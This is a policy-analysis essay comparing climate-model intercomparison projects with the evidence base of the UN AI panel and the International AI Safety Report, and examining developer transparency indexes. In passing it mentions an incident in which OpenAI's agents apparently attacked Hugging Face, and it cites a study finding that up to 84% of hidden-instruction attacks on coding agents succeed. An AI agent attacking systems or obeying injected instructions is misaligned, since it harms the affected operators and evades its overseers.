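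In March 2024 the CMIP International Project Office asked centres whether they planned to contribute "given the timeline outlined (data delivery by end 2026)". Its *Fast Track v2 survey analysis* (2024) reports that twenty-seven said yes and one said no. Some of those commitments were limited, with six respondents rating only one family of experiments as likely or very likely to be finished by then.

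The written comments are better evidence of motives. One group wanted to limit the burden of the Fast Track so that it could work on a future version of its model, which it thought would do more for science. A group that does the runs despite regarding them as a burden presumably has a reason other than its own curiosity. In the January survey, one centre was likewise willing to contribute to AR7 but doubted that it could efficiently serve the IPCC's cycle and science at the same time. Yet 22 respondents in March also planned to join comparisons after the Fast Track that scientists organise for their own purposes and on their own timetables.

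These surveys cannot show whether IPCC demand brought centres into CMIP. The respondents were already involved in CMIP, so the surveys miss centres that had stayed out or might leave. A centre's plan to deliver data also doesn't show why it takes part. To learn that, the office would have had to ask centres what they would do if the IPCC stopped using CMIP, and it did not.

The people who organise the specialised comparisons appear more interested in the IPCC than the centres are. The CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v2 survey analysis* (2024) for the wider community reports that all but one of the comparison projects that responded planned to align with the Fast Track's timeline. The organisers of the exception felt their project was too small. Respondents also urged CMIP not to imply that the Fast Track would supply the only simulations relevant to AR7.

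An earlier and larger survey about CMIP6 came closer to asking about motives. Its questionnaire, WCRP's *CMIP Community next steps survey*, asked how critical CMIP was to an institution's mission, funding and priorities, and how important it was to align each round with the IPCC. *CMIP6 Community Survey Outcomes* (O'Rourke, 2022) reported the main findings from 318 responses. Many respondents were unhappy about the timing in relation to the IPCC and the pressure to meet AR6 deadlines, but still wanted to keep the alignment "in some form". Some suggested tying only a core of experiments to the IPCC's schedule.

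People were willing to keep an arrangement that had caused them so much trouble, which suggests that they valued it. But O'Rourke doesn't say how many institutions considered CMIP critical to their funding or mission. The call for responses was also open to everyone and particularly encouraged people who use the data. These users lose little from a tight deadline, because the centres do the work.

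### Money and scientific returns

The IPCC does not pay for any of these simulations. Dunne and colleagues describe participation in CMIP as ad hoc and dependent on national funders with differing priorities. Germany's federal research ministry, for example, funded the country's contribution to CMIP6.

Recent events in the United States are a fairly good test of how much IPCC demand matters. AR7 needs American results as much as AR6 did, but funding has become uncertain, and a centre cannot run the experiments without a budget. *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling* (Harvey, 2026) reported in March on the four American groups that usually take part. The group at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) planned to continue, although the agency had lost more than 2,000 employees in 2025. NASA expected to be represented, but the White House had withheld money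 for its science missions. The National Center for Atmospheric Research was waiting for guidance from a government that intended to dismantle it, and it was unclear whether the Department of Energy's group would take part.

Funding and assessment demand overlap as explanations. A government might pay for climate modelling partly because it wants its scientists' work in the IPCC's reports, and the IPCC would then influence the centres through their budgets. There is little direct evidence of this. One centre in the January 2024 survey was seeking local money by arguing that CMIP7 would add something new to CMIP6. John Dunne, who works at the NOAA laboratory and co-chairs the CMIP panel, made his case to Harvey by citing domestic users such as the military and insurance experts. Neither argument relies on the IPCC.

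Centres that contribute to CMIP also get free scrutiny of their models from researchers around the world, which they could not get without taking part. Access to data is a weak reason to contribute. Harvey notes that American groups gave about 1 petabyte of data to CMIP6 and gained access to about 15, but the archive has been open to anyone since CMIP3, so a centre that gives nothing can download the same 15 petabytes.

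That scrutiny helps model developers less than AMIP's founders hoped. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues examined 280 papers that used CMIP5 results. Of these, 98 tried to explain the models' behaviour, and none looked at how the models represent small-scale processes such as cloud formation, which is where many of the errors come from. *Towards Systematic Benchmarking of Climate Model Performance* (Gleckler, 2014) adds that the papers usually take several years to appear, by which time the developers may have moved on to a newer version.

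Prestige is probably part of the explanation. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues describe each CMIP round as an international rendezvous where a group needed its newest model to have a voice. It is hard to tell how much of this prestige came from the IPCC and how much from the scientific community. Four of the seven figures in AR4's summary for policymakers used CMIP results, and a national modelling centre might not want its model missing from them. But nearly the whole field had already taken part in AMIP before any of those figures existed.

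### What arrived after the deadline

According to Dunne and colleagues, climate centres were already facing requests from many separate comparison projects in CMIP6, and their eagerness to finish in time for AR6 added to the pressure. This is good evidence that the IPCC affects when centres work, but little evidence of why they joined CMIP.

Climate centres kept publishing CMIP6 output after AR6's deadlines for new papers, which suggests that getting into the report was not their only goal. According to Durack and colleagues, centres published 0.1 petabytes in 2018, 3.3 in 2019 and 3.1 in 2020. AR6's physical-science volume stopped accepting new papers at the end of January 2021, but centres published 1.8 petabytes that year, 3.3 in 2022 and 0.8 in 2023, and were adding data at a rate of 2.1 petabytes a year in 2024. The other two AR6 volumes had closed to new papers by the end of 2021, so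 roughly two-fifths of the archive arrived too late for any part of the report.

The volume of data published does not measure its importance. A centre may well have published its main scenario runs first and bulkier output from finer-grained models later, and that order would itself be a sign of the IPCC's influence. Even so, centres kept spending money and staff time on CMIP6 for years after the IPCC had finished with it. After modelling groups asked for support, the organisers also set up CMIP6Plus, an interim round outside the IPCC's timetable (CMIP, 2023).

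### The ozone assessments

Like IPCC reports, international assessments of the ozone layer depend on common model experiments. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, requires governments to review their controls at least every four years in light of current science. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme organise scientific assessments for these reviews. Their forecasts of when the ozone layer will recover come from chemistry-climate models, which simulate the reactions that create and destroy ozone along with the movement of the atmosphere.

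The modellers began to compare these models systematically in 2003, in a project called CCMVal. Its first round included 13 models and provided results for the 2006 ozone assessment. The second included 18 and provided results for the 2010 assessment. The Chemistry-Climate Model Initiative succeeded CCMVal in the following decade, and later organised a set of runs specifically to support the 2022 assessment.

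Here too, a fixed series of reports gave modellers a deadline, and they organised their rounds around it. But the ozone assessments had been coming out since the 1980s, so the demand existed many years before the comparison did. Demand alone was evidently not enough. The comparison had to wait until there were enough chemistry-climate models to compare and a research programme ready to organise the work.

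The ozone case is not an independent test of whether reports persuade centres to join, because many of the same institutions contribute to both sets of comparisons and had already learned from AMIP and CMIP how to run a comparison. The common protocol again came from scientists in the World Climate Research Programme. The case does show that a report smaller and more specialised than the IPCC's can set a modelling community's schedule.

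### How much the IPCC explains

The evidence that assessment demand affected climate centres is strongest for timing. Since CMIP3, the IPCC's schedule has influenced when centres run their experiments, and the ozone assessments have had the same effect on a smaller scale. The failure of 2001 showed that this works only if the experiment designers have their instructions ready years before the report is due.

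The IPCC probably led climate centres to do more work than they would otherwise have done, especially on scenarios. It is much less likely to have brought in many centres that would otherwise have stayed out of model comparisons, since nearly the whole field had joined AMIP. No one knows how many of the 49 centres in CMIP6 joined because of the IPCC. Some of the newer ones may have, but the surveys do not distinguish them from the rest.

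There is little sign that the IPCC was what led modellers to make their results comparable. They wanted comparable results to find their own mistakes, and they had a protocol before the IPCC had a use for it. The IPCC's requests extended that protocol to new experiments and gave centres another reason to accept a tiresome data format.

For AI, this precedent favours the supply-line and standing-service views over the trusted-panel view, because climate centres were already comparing their models when the IPCC gave them a deadline and a list of questions. The history also gives little support to the law-first view, because governments brought centres in with budgets and computer time, not legal duties. Computer time would do little to attract frontier AI developers, which have more of it than any government institute that might test their models.

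## What the AI reports use now and what they may ask for

After 2001, CMIP's organisers planned part of their work around the results that IPCC authors said they lacked. The IPCC could make those gaps known, but it has never had the power to order a climate simulation. Whether the AI reports' writers could similarly influence which evaluations are run depends on how they get results now and whether their mandates let them request different ones.

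### Ten results from the UN report

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI introduces its evidence with a chart of the best scores since January 2024 on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) and FrontierMath (mathematical reasoning). The panel took the data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark scores and runs some tests itself.

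The chart's vertical axis is labelled "best published score", so each point is the highest score anyone had published by that date. Readers cannot see which model achieved it, who ran the test or what setup they used. If the setup changed between two points, part of the rise may come from better tools or more computation. That hardly matters for GPQA Diamond, where the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. It would matter to a reader who wanted to know which developer was ahead, but the chart is not meant to show that.

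The table traces ten evaluation results from the report, including all five measures in its two charts of AI capabilities. The other five come from passages on AI agents, cybersecurity, persuasion and health. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines roughly 40 benchmarks into one scale. RE-Bench is a set of AI research tasks, and CyberGym tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, helped make Humanity's Last Exam and keeps a leaderboard for it.

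| Result in the UN report | Source the panel cites | Who produced it | Test setup in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam: best score up from 8% to 45% | Scale AI | Scale AI | none |
| GPQA Diamond: up from 36% to about 95% | Epoch AI | Epoch AI or another publisher of scores | none |
| FrontierMath: up from 19% to 88% | Epoch AI | Epoch AI or another publisher of scores | none |
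| Epoch Capabilities Index: rising by 15.3 points a year, previously 8.1 | Epoch AI | Epoch AI, from other people's benchmarks | none |
| Length of tasks that AI agents complete: doubling every 4.6 months, previously 6.6 | Epoch AI | METR | none |
| RE-Bench: AI agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours | research paper | METR | time allowed |
| CyberGym: 83.1% success | none | probably Anthropic | number and kind of tasks |
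| Hidden instructions: up to 84% of attacks on coding agents succeed | preprint | academic researchers | method of attack |
| Persuasion: further training makes a model up to 51% more persuasive | article in *Science* | UK AI Security Institute and universities | none |
| Patient triage: 93% accuracy, against 85% for a foreign product | trade magazine | unclear | none |

The UN panel got all five measures in the charts through Epoch AI, even where someone else ran the tests. Epoch AI therefore already does for the panel some of what CMIP's archive does for the IPCC, by gathering scattered results into a form that report authors can use. Unlike CMIP, though, it has to accept many of the results as they are.

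The CyberGym score is the clearest case of a result that probably came from a developer. The panel gives no reference for it, but the surrounding passage is about Anthropic's Mythos model and cites Anthropic's announcement of a project to secure critical software. The panel gives the number of tasks in the test, 1,507, but not how long the agent had, how many attempts it could make or which tools it used.

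The triage result is harder to trace. The panel names neither the winning health assistant nor the foreign product. It cites an article in *Scientific Computing World* about an assistant built on GigaChat, a model from the Russian bank Sber. A government looking to buy such a system could not tell from the report whether the developer had evaluated its own product.

Only the persuasion result involves a government AI institute, and it comes from a published experiment, not from the tests that institutes run on frontier models before release. Those are the tests outsiders most need a government to run.

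The report also presents some evidence from developers as more general than it is. The panel writes that AI developers are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code, but its source is a blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about his own company. The reference list does not distinguish company documents from independent research, so readers have to recognise the names to tell them apart.

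A 58-page report for governments can't reasonably be expected to include full test setups. The IPCC's summaries also don't describe how each centre ran the quadrupled carbon dioxide experiment, but they can omit this because CMIP's protocol fixes the main conditions for every model and a specialist can look up the rest. For most of the UN panel's ten results, a specialist would have to go back to several publishers and might still find that the setups differed.

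### How the AI Safety Report starts

Bengio and colleagues open the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report with a list of seven developments since the previous edition. One is that AI agents can now reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. METR measures progress by how long tasks take a person, but the list does not name an evaluator or specify what success rate counts as reliable. The rate matters because the tasks an agent can complete half the time are much longer than those it can complete nine times in ten.

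Two other items on the list concern the risks that governments probably worry about most, and both rely on evidence from AI companies. The warning about biological weapons is based on the companies' own pre-release tests, and the evidence that state-associated groups use AI in cyberattacks comes from their security analyses. The companies were well placed to produce this evidence because they had the unreleased models and the records of how people used the released ones, and a better archive of public benchmark scores would not replace it.

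People who produce evaluations also help write the AI Safety Report. Its writing group includes Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research and Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The IPCC has a similar overlap, because the scientists who know a subject well enough to assess it have usually published on it.

Eighteen companies and other industry organisations reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers include reviewers' comments where they think it appropriate, so a company can point out a mistake or a missed result but cannot insist on a change. The list of reviewers does not include xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

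The 2026 edition also used new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios and forecasts. Bengio mentions this in his foreword as a way of making the report more useful. He does not say whether the two organisations did the research for the report, but its use shows that the writers can work with new results from outside partners without doing studies of their own.

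The two reports also rely on each other. The UN panel cites the AI Safety Report for AI systems' gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and for the finding that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Readers should not treat the reports' agreement on such points as independent confirmation, especially as Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other.

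### The UN panel on its own supply

The UN panel openly acknowledges that it can check very little. It notes that the law requires some disclosures, but concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Developers also set the risk thresholds above which they restrict their own models, with no standardised evaluation or outside verification. The panel takes its finding that jurisdictions have no comparable evaluation standards from Stanford University's *AI Index*, a yearly collection of AI statistics.

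The panel thinks AI needs independent third-party assessment similar to that for medicines and aircraft. It also says outside evaluators need deeper access to closed models to examine their internal workings for signs of dishonesty. Evaluations of AI agents lack standardisation and are hard to reproduce. Realistic test environments cost more to build than quizzes, and few organisations have invested enough to create them.

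In its chapter on the economy, the panel argues that countries will struggle to measure AI's effects unless developers give national statisticians more access. This is close to a request for data, though the panel addresses it to no one in particular. It suggests that the panel's members think their mandate allows them to name a missing dataset or the companies that hold it.

### The UN panel's mandate

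Under resolution 79/325, the panel issues scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The UN General Assembly asked for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when the panel considers them necessary. The panel may also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

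The resolution contains nothing about calling for data, setting a test protocol or commissioning tests. These three activities fit the mandate to different degrees.

A call for data would fit the panel's role fairly easily. The panel could invite developers and evaluators to submit results before its 2027 report, much as it has already promised to consult scientists. Submission would be voluntary, and if the panel accepted only results that the sender had already published, it would still be assessing existing research.

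A protocol is more awkward. The panel could explain which results would let it compare models, including the tools and computing effort that testers should report, and a working group could draw up the details with outside help, but some governments might object that a UN body was setting standards indirectly. The panel would be less likely to draw this objection if it described what it needed as a reader of research and left an evaluation organisation to write and maintain the protocol. The IPCC and CMIP have divided the work this way since before AR4.

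Commissioning tests fits worst, because a panel that pays for a new study is no longer confined to existing research. The panel could get a similar result if a government or foundation paid an evaluator separately and the evaluator published the findings in time for the report. The panel would influence the research without paying for it, although critics might reasonably ask who had chosen the test.

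The mandate also excludes military uses of AI, because the Assembly limited the panel's activities to "the non-military domain". The panel interprets this as excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies insofar as it concerns the military. The panel could presumably use a test of whether a chatbot helps an amateur make a pathogen, but not a test of how useful the chatbot is to a state weapons programme. Cybersecurity is harder to divide, because criminals, companies and armies can all use the same skill at finding software flaws. The UN panel could use a shared set of cyber evaluations only if the designers kept the civilian results separate.

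Governments could give the panel a wider role. In its plans for future work, the panel says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". The Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel. The review falls in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, a few months after the first comprehensive report is due. If the panel specified in that report which conclusions it could not reach because it lacked comparable results, governments would have a concrete reason to add evaluations to its tasks.

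### Money and staff

The panel does not have the means to run a testing programme. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to provide a secretariat "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. The *Preliminary Report* says the panel could not have done its work without support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. No AI developer is among the donors. The resolution would allow one to donate, but the panel would lose much of its credibility if it took money from a company while assessing its models.

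The UN's special envoy for technology, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat together with the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The secretariat includes staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, and according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, it does not direct the scientific work. Three people from the United Nations University helped edit and draft the *Preliminary Report*. They answered to the panel on substance and to the university only for administration.

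None of these UN bodies tests frontier models. The AI Safety Report has easier access to technical help, since the UK AI Security Institute provides nine of the fourteen people in its secretariat. Their job is operational support, but the institute could explain to the writers why two test results are not comparable.

### What a thematic brief can do

The panel can respond to events fairly quickly through its thematic briefs. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #79*. The panel published its brief on the attack in September, as an advance unedited version, so that it would be ready for world leaders' annual week of meetings in New York. A brief could also set out which evaluation results the next annual report will need. The panel's announced topics, such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance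 instruments, do not include model evaluations, but the list is open-ended.

The first brief drew criticism that such a request might also face. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel chose this incident over others. They object that the panel treated the attack mainly as a failure of the model's alignment, whereas they see a failure of corporate oversight. They also criticise the panel for being opaque.

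This criticism is a little unfair to the brief, since the panel did say the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. But a request for evaluations would face stronger versions of the same objections, because whoever chooses the test also chooses what to look for. A protocol that measures whether an agent pursues goals of its own does not test whether the company running it had secured its network. If the panel asked for only one of these kinds of result without publishing its reasons, critics could say it had settled the argument in advance.

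### The AI Safety Report's looser position

The AI Safety Report was requested at the Bletchley summit and has no equivalent of resolution 79/325. The writing team has full discretion over its content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work.

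This leaves Bengio and his writers freer than the UN panel. They could publish a call for evaluation results, or a list of the details that every result should include, without first working out whether a General Assembly resolution allowed it. Their report's narrower scope also helps, because nearly all of it concerns the models that a shared evaluation would test. But like the UN panel, they have no authority over developers, and because their report is a synthesis, they would have to leave the testing to others.

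Nobody is required to produce another AI Safety Report, which is its weakness. The second edition came out in time for the AI summit in India. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* describes the summits as relying on informal governance, agendas set by each host and an ad hoc secretariat. Hosts are lined up through 2028, so there will be occasions for further editions, but the report's future depends on governments still wanting it and somebody funding it.

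An evaluator deciding whether to build a test around a report needs some confidence that the report will be published. The UN panel offers more assurance, because its founding resolution provides for a yearly report and its members serve until 2029. A formal guarantee may not be essential, though, since CMIP's organisers began planning their sixth round before the IPCC had committed to AR6.

### What government approval would add

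The UN panel is not intergovernmental in the IPCC's sense, though people often call it an IPCC for AI. The IPCC's members are governments, and their delegates approve each volume's summary for policymakers line by line in a meeting with the scientists who wrote it. The scientists can reject wording that the underlying chapters do not support. Delegates accept the chapters themselves without going through every line.

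The UN panel consists of 40 individuals. As UN experts on mission, they have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government, and neither governments nor UN officials approve their findings. The *Preliminary Report* represents a broad consensus among the members, but no member has to endorse every point. Governments appointed the members, and some governments fund the panel. The co-chairs also report to the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear its views. For the AI Safety Report, advisers nominated by governments comment on the draft but give only technical feedback.

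Pouget and colleagues recommended two AI reports, one of which governments would help write. The two reports that now exist are both independent, and governments do not approve the text of either.

The main benefit of approval is that a government cannot easily dismiss a sentence it has agreed to. Suppose the American and Chinese governments approved a summary sentence saying that nobody could compare developers' tests for biological risk because each developer used its own protocol. Officials in both countries could then cite it when they asked their companies for a common test. In climate science the effect is more direct, because many of the governments that approve the IPCC's summaries also pay for climate modelling. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from other sources, so a government that accepted the text would still have to persuade or compel them to act on it.

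Approval would also slow the panel down. The panel published its first report about three months after it first met, whereas in 2021 delegates needed about two weeks just to approve the summary of AR6's physical-science volume, after governments had already commented on drafts. The greater harm would be to the content. The IPCC works by consensus, so a few determined governments can delay a sentence until the authors soften it. In AI, the governments with the strongest reasons to object would be those whose companies hold the missing results. They might have blocked the finding that safety depends on developers' goodwill.

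For shared evaluations, this does not look like a good trade-off. The centres used CMIP's protocols without governments approving them line by line. The panel could seek political support for a request without giving up control of its text. The co-chairs of the 2027 Global Dialogue have to hold consultations among governments on the priorities for international AI governance, and comparable evaluations could be one of those priorities. Governments would then endorse the request for evidence and leave the panel to interpret the evidence.

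### The American vote

The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote, so no government formally opposed it. In February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with the United States against. According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, the American representative said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence. She also complained that the selection of members had not been transparent. Tucker and colleagues make a similar complaint about the panel from a very different political position.

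The vote took no legal powers from the panel, which already had no right to American companies' data. Despite the vote, two of the panel's 40 members are from the United States, the most that any country may have. The vote also does not forbid companies to answer questions from the UN.

The AI Safety Report provides some evidence of how American companies behave when their government is not closely involved. The United States was not among the 29 countries that nominated advisers to the 2026 edition, although China was. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI still reviewed the draft. This is only modest grounds for optimism that companies would share their test results, because commenting on a draft takes a company little effort and lets it correct what others write about it, while handing over an unflattering result is a much bigger concession.

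The American government's access to the companies may matter more than its vote. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess the model's capabilities, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their cyber capabilities. The White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August but did not publish it (Hiscott et al., 2026). If officials apply the same tests to every company, they are building a shared evaluation of American models that the UN panel cannot read.

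A developer whose next release may depend on these officials' goodwill has reason to be careful about sending the same results to a body they voted against. It might also be unable to share some results if the government considers a model's ability to break into computer systems a national security matter. These are inferences from the companies' incentives, and a company might decide that openness towards the rest of the world is worth some conflict with its own government.

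The problem mostly affects tests that need a developer's help, such as tests of unreleased models or of models with their safeguards turned off. Once a model is on sale to the public, an evaluator in Nairobi or Singapore can pay for access, run a common protocol and publish the scores, and the UN panel may cite them whether or not the US government approves.

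## Whether AI developers respond when a public assessment asks

The best evidence on whether developers would help with tests of unreleased models comes from public assessments that have asked AI companies for information but could not require them to answer. University researchers run one, an advocacy group runs another, and the OECD runs a third for the G7 governments.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

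The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much developers disclose about their foundation models, from the training data to how customers use the finished product. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many uses, and they include frontier models and many smaller ones. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Bommasani, who wants the AI Safety Report to focus on synthesis, is one of the index's leaders.

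In its first round, in October 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored ten companies on what they had already published and let them dispute the result. The average score was 37 out of 100. In the second round, in May 2024, it asked 19 companies for a report addressing every indicator, and 14 provided one. The average rose to 58, largely because companies disclosed information they had not published before, on about 17 indicators each.

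Fewer companies reported in the third round. The team contacted 23 companies and received seven reports, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The reports came from AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer, all of which had also reported in 2024. Anthropic and Mistral had reported in 2024 but did not report again. The team scored both from public sources, along with xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the image company Midjourney.

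Ten other companies did not take part. Stability AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI never replied, while Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third said this sort of transparency was not appropriate for a company that sells to businesses, which is hard to accept because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focus on business customers.

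The average score fell to about 41, which Wan and colleagues present as a reversal of earlier progress. The comparison is weak because only nine indicators stayed the same and the team deliberately made some of the others stricter. The drop from 14 reports to seven is firmer evidence that companies had become less willing to take part, although harder questions may be part of the reason.

Companies responded when they saw their provisional scores, which the team sent to every company whether or not it had submitted a report. On average, companies clarified or corrected their entries on 19 indicators, and scores rose by almost ten points. But five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid ranking low but have little reason to aim high.

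The companies' answers about evaluations would be the least useful to an AI report. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts others would need to repeat the tests. Neither is a frontier developer. Four companies published risk evaluations when they released a model, and outsiders could repeat only IBM's. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model worked out an answer or had seen it before.

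### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven experts graded nine companies using public documents, news reports, benchmark scores and the companies' answers to a 35-question survey. The survey covers matters that companies seldom publish, such as how they treat whistleblowers, who tests their models before release, and whether those testers have financial ties to the company.

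Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) answered the institute's survey, and the institute published their responses in full. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer, though xAI had answered earlier surveys. In the previous round, five of eight companies responded (Fortune, 2025), which the institute called "a win for transparency" in its press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). This round also had five respondents, but out of nine companies.

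Some answers were unflattering. For example, OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. So at least one leading developer will disclose such a fact on the record when asked a specific question.

The five companies that answered the survey also received the five highest overall grades, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the round when it stopped answering. Companies with better safety practices presumably have more to report, which could explain much of this pattern. But responding is also one of the 37 indicators, and the answers give the graders evidence they would otherwise lack, so a company that notices the pattern has a reason to reply.

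The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. It also has strong views, and its index records whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that dislikes the institute's politics might still answer the UN panel, which makes no such recommendations.

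### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 governments launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. Since February 2025, the OECD has invited these organisations to explain how they follow the code, using a standard questionnaire. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* sets out this arrangement, which resembles a request from a scientific assessment more closely than either index does, because governments request the information, an international organisation publishes the answers, and its analysts review them. The process also has a cut-off date, and reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 will feed into the next review.

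Nineteen organisations supplied the first batch of reports, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the total for 2025 reached 25. By 19 November 2026, the OECD had listed another 35 for that year. Most of the growth came from organisations far from the frontier of AI development, including the Paris transport operator RATP. A Korean preparatory school has reported in both years.

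The OECD introduced a simpler version of the questionnaire in May 2026 to encourage smaller organisations to join. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026), but only about 20 of them had a published report by mid-November. Amazon, which had reported in 2025, and Mistral, which had not, were among those without one.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both 2025 and 2026. Google reported in 2025 and probably again in 2026. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have never reported. The Future of Life Institute notes that the three Chinese companies are not based in a G7 country, but organisations from India, Israel and Korea, which are also outside the G7, have reported.

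The questionnaire covers how an organisation manages risks and keeps its models secure, but it does not include a common test for every organisation to run. The OECD publishes each report without checking it and tells organisations to leave out anything confidential. A reader can therefore compare how OpenAI and Anthropic describe their testing, but not how their models performed on the same test.

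### Who answers whom

The table shows how nine developers responded to the latest requests from these three assessments. The last column covers the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has some legal weight.

| Developer | Sent a report to the transparency index (2025) | Answered the safety survey (July 2026) | Reported under the Hiroshima framework | EU code of practice |
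|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes | 2025 and 2026 | signed |
| Google | yes | yes | 2025, probably 2026 | signed |
| Anthropic | no | yes | 2025 and 2026 | signed |
| Meta | yes | yes | no | declined |
| Z.ai | no | yes | no | no public position |
| Mistral | no | no | pledged for 2026 | signed |
| xAI | no | no | no | signed the safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | no | no | no | no public position |
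| Alibaba | no | no | no | no public position |

Few companies seem to have a consistent policy on such requests. Meta sent a long report to university researchers but nothing to the OECD, while Anthropic did the opposite. Companies also drop out between rounds, as Anthropic and xAI did.

These gaps would be more serious for a shared evaluation than for an index. If one of the 49 centres in CMIP6 had failed to deliver, scientists would hardly have noticed. But there are so few frontier developers that a comparison without Meta, xAI or the Chinese companies would leave out much of what governments want to know. The UN panel may get a better response from Chinese developers than the two indexes or the G7 did, because China is a UN member and did not vote against the panel's members, but there is no direct evidence of that yet.

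Several of the largest developers answer questions that no law requires them to answer, which gives Suleyman and Schmidt's trusted-panel view some support on participation. The view has very little support on comparability, because none of the three assessments has asked a frontier developer to run a common test.

### AIMIP

Companies have run a common test on another kind of AI, models that simulate weather and climate, through the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP). Its organisers based it on AMIP, the early comparison that nearly every climate centre joined. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol and the first results.

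Each model simulates the atmosphere from late 1978 to the end of 2024, using observed sea temperatures and sea ice. Groups may train it only on data from 1979 to 2014 in ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather, so the last ten years test it on data not used in training. Each group produces five versions of the simulation, repeats the exercise with the sea surface 2 and 4 degrees warmer, and delivers the output in a format that follows CMIP's conventions.

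Six groups submitted eight models: Google Research, Nvidia, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the ArchesWeather group, the University of Maryland, and the University of Washington. Ai2, a nonprofit, led the project, and the University of Washington worked with Nvidia on its model.

Taking part involved concessions. Ai2 had to train a new variant of its model that did not use carbon dioxide as an input. The protocol forbids this input because carbon dioxide rises so steadily that a model can infer the date from it and memorise when particular events happened. Groups are also expected to document their training in detail and release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The journal's executive editor then would not let the paper go forward until the code and data were in permanent archives, and the groups had complied by late July, according to the discussion page for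 *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026).

The participants also published their models' failures. *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) reports that some models badly underestimated the warming of recent decades. When the sea was set 2 or 4 degrees warmer, the models' predictions diverged widely and some looked physically implausible.

In return, the groups got a chance to win over climate scientists. One of AIMIP's stated goals is to improve the "visibility and credibility" of AI models in the field. The results helped, because the AI models typically reproduced the past average climate better than a conventional model did, and the best of them halved the error in fields such as near-surface air temperature. Other scientists are already analysing the output, so the groups also benefit from their scrutiny.

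The common protocol did not make the models fully comparable. In *Reviewer Comments on “AIMIP Phase 1”*, an anonymous referee pointed out that the training data for the model from Washington and Nvidia ran up to June 2016 and so included part of the test period. The referee also argued that the comparison can show which system does better but not why, because the models differ in so many ways. A second referee thought the paper was ready to publish. Frontier AI evaluators would have the same difficulty explaining why one system does better, because developers' systems also differ in several ways at once.

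Henn traces AIMIP to conversations among modelling groups, which wanted a rigorous way to tell whether the new models were reliable. It was not created to supply an assessment report. Its origin, like the history of AMIP, suggests that groups will accept a shared protocol when they have their own scientific reasons to do so.

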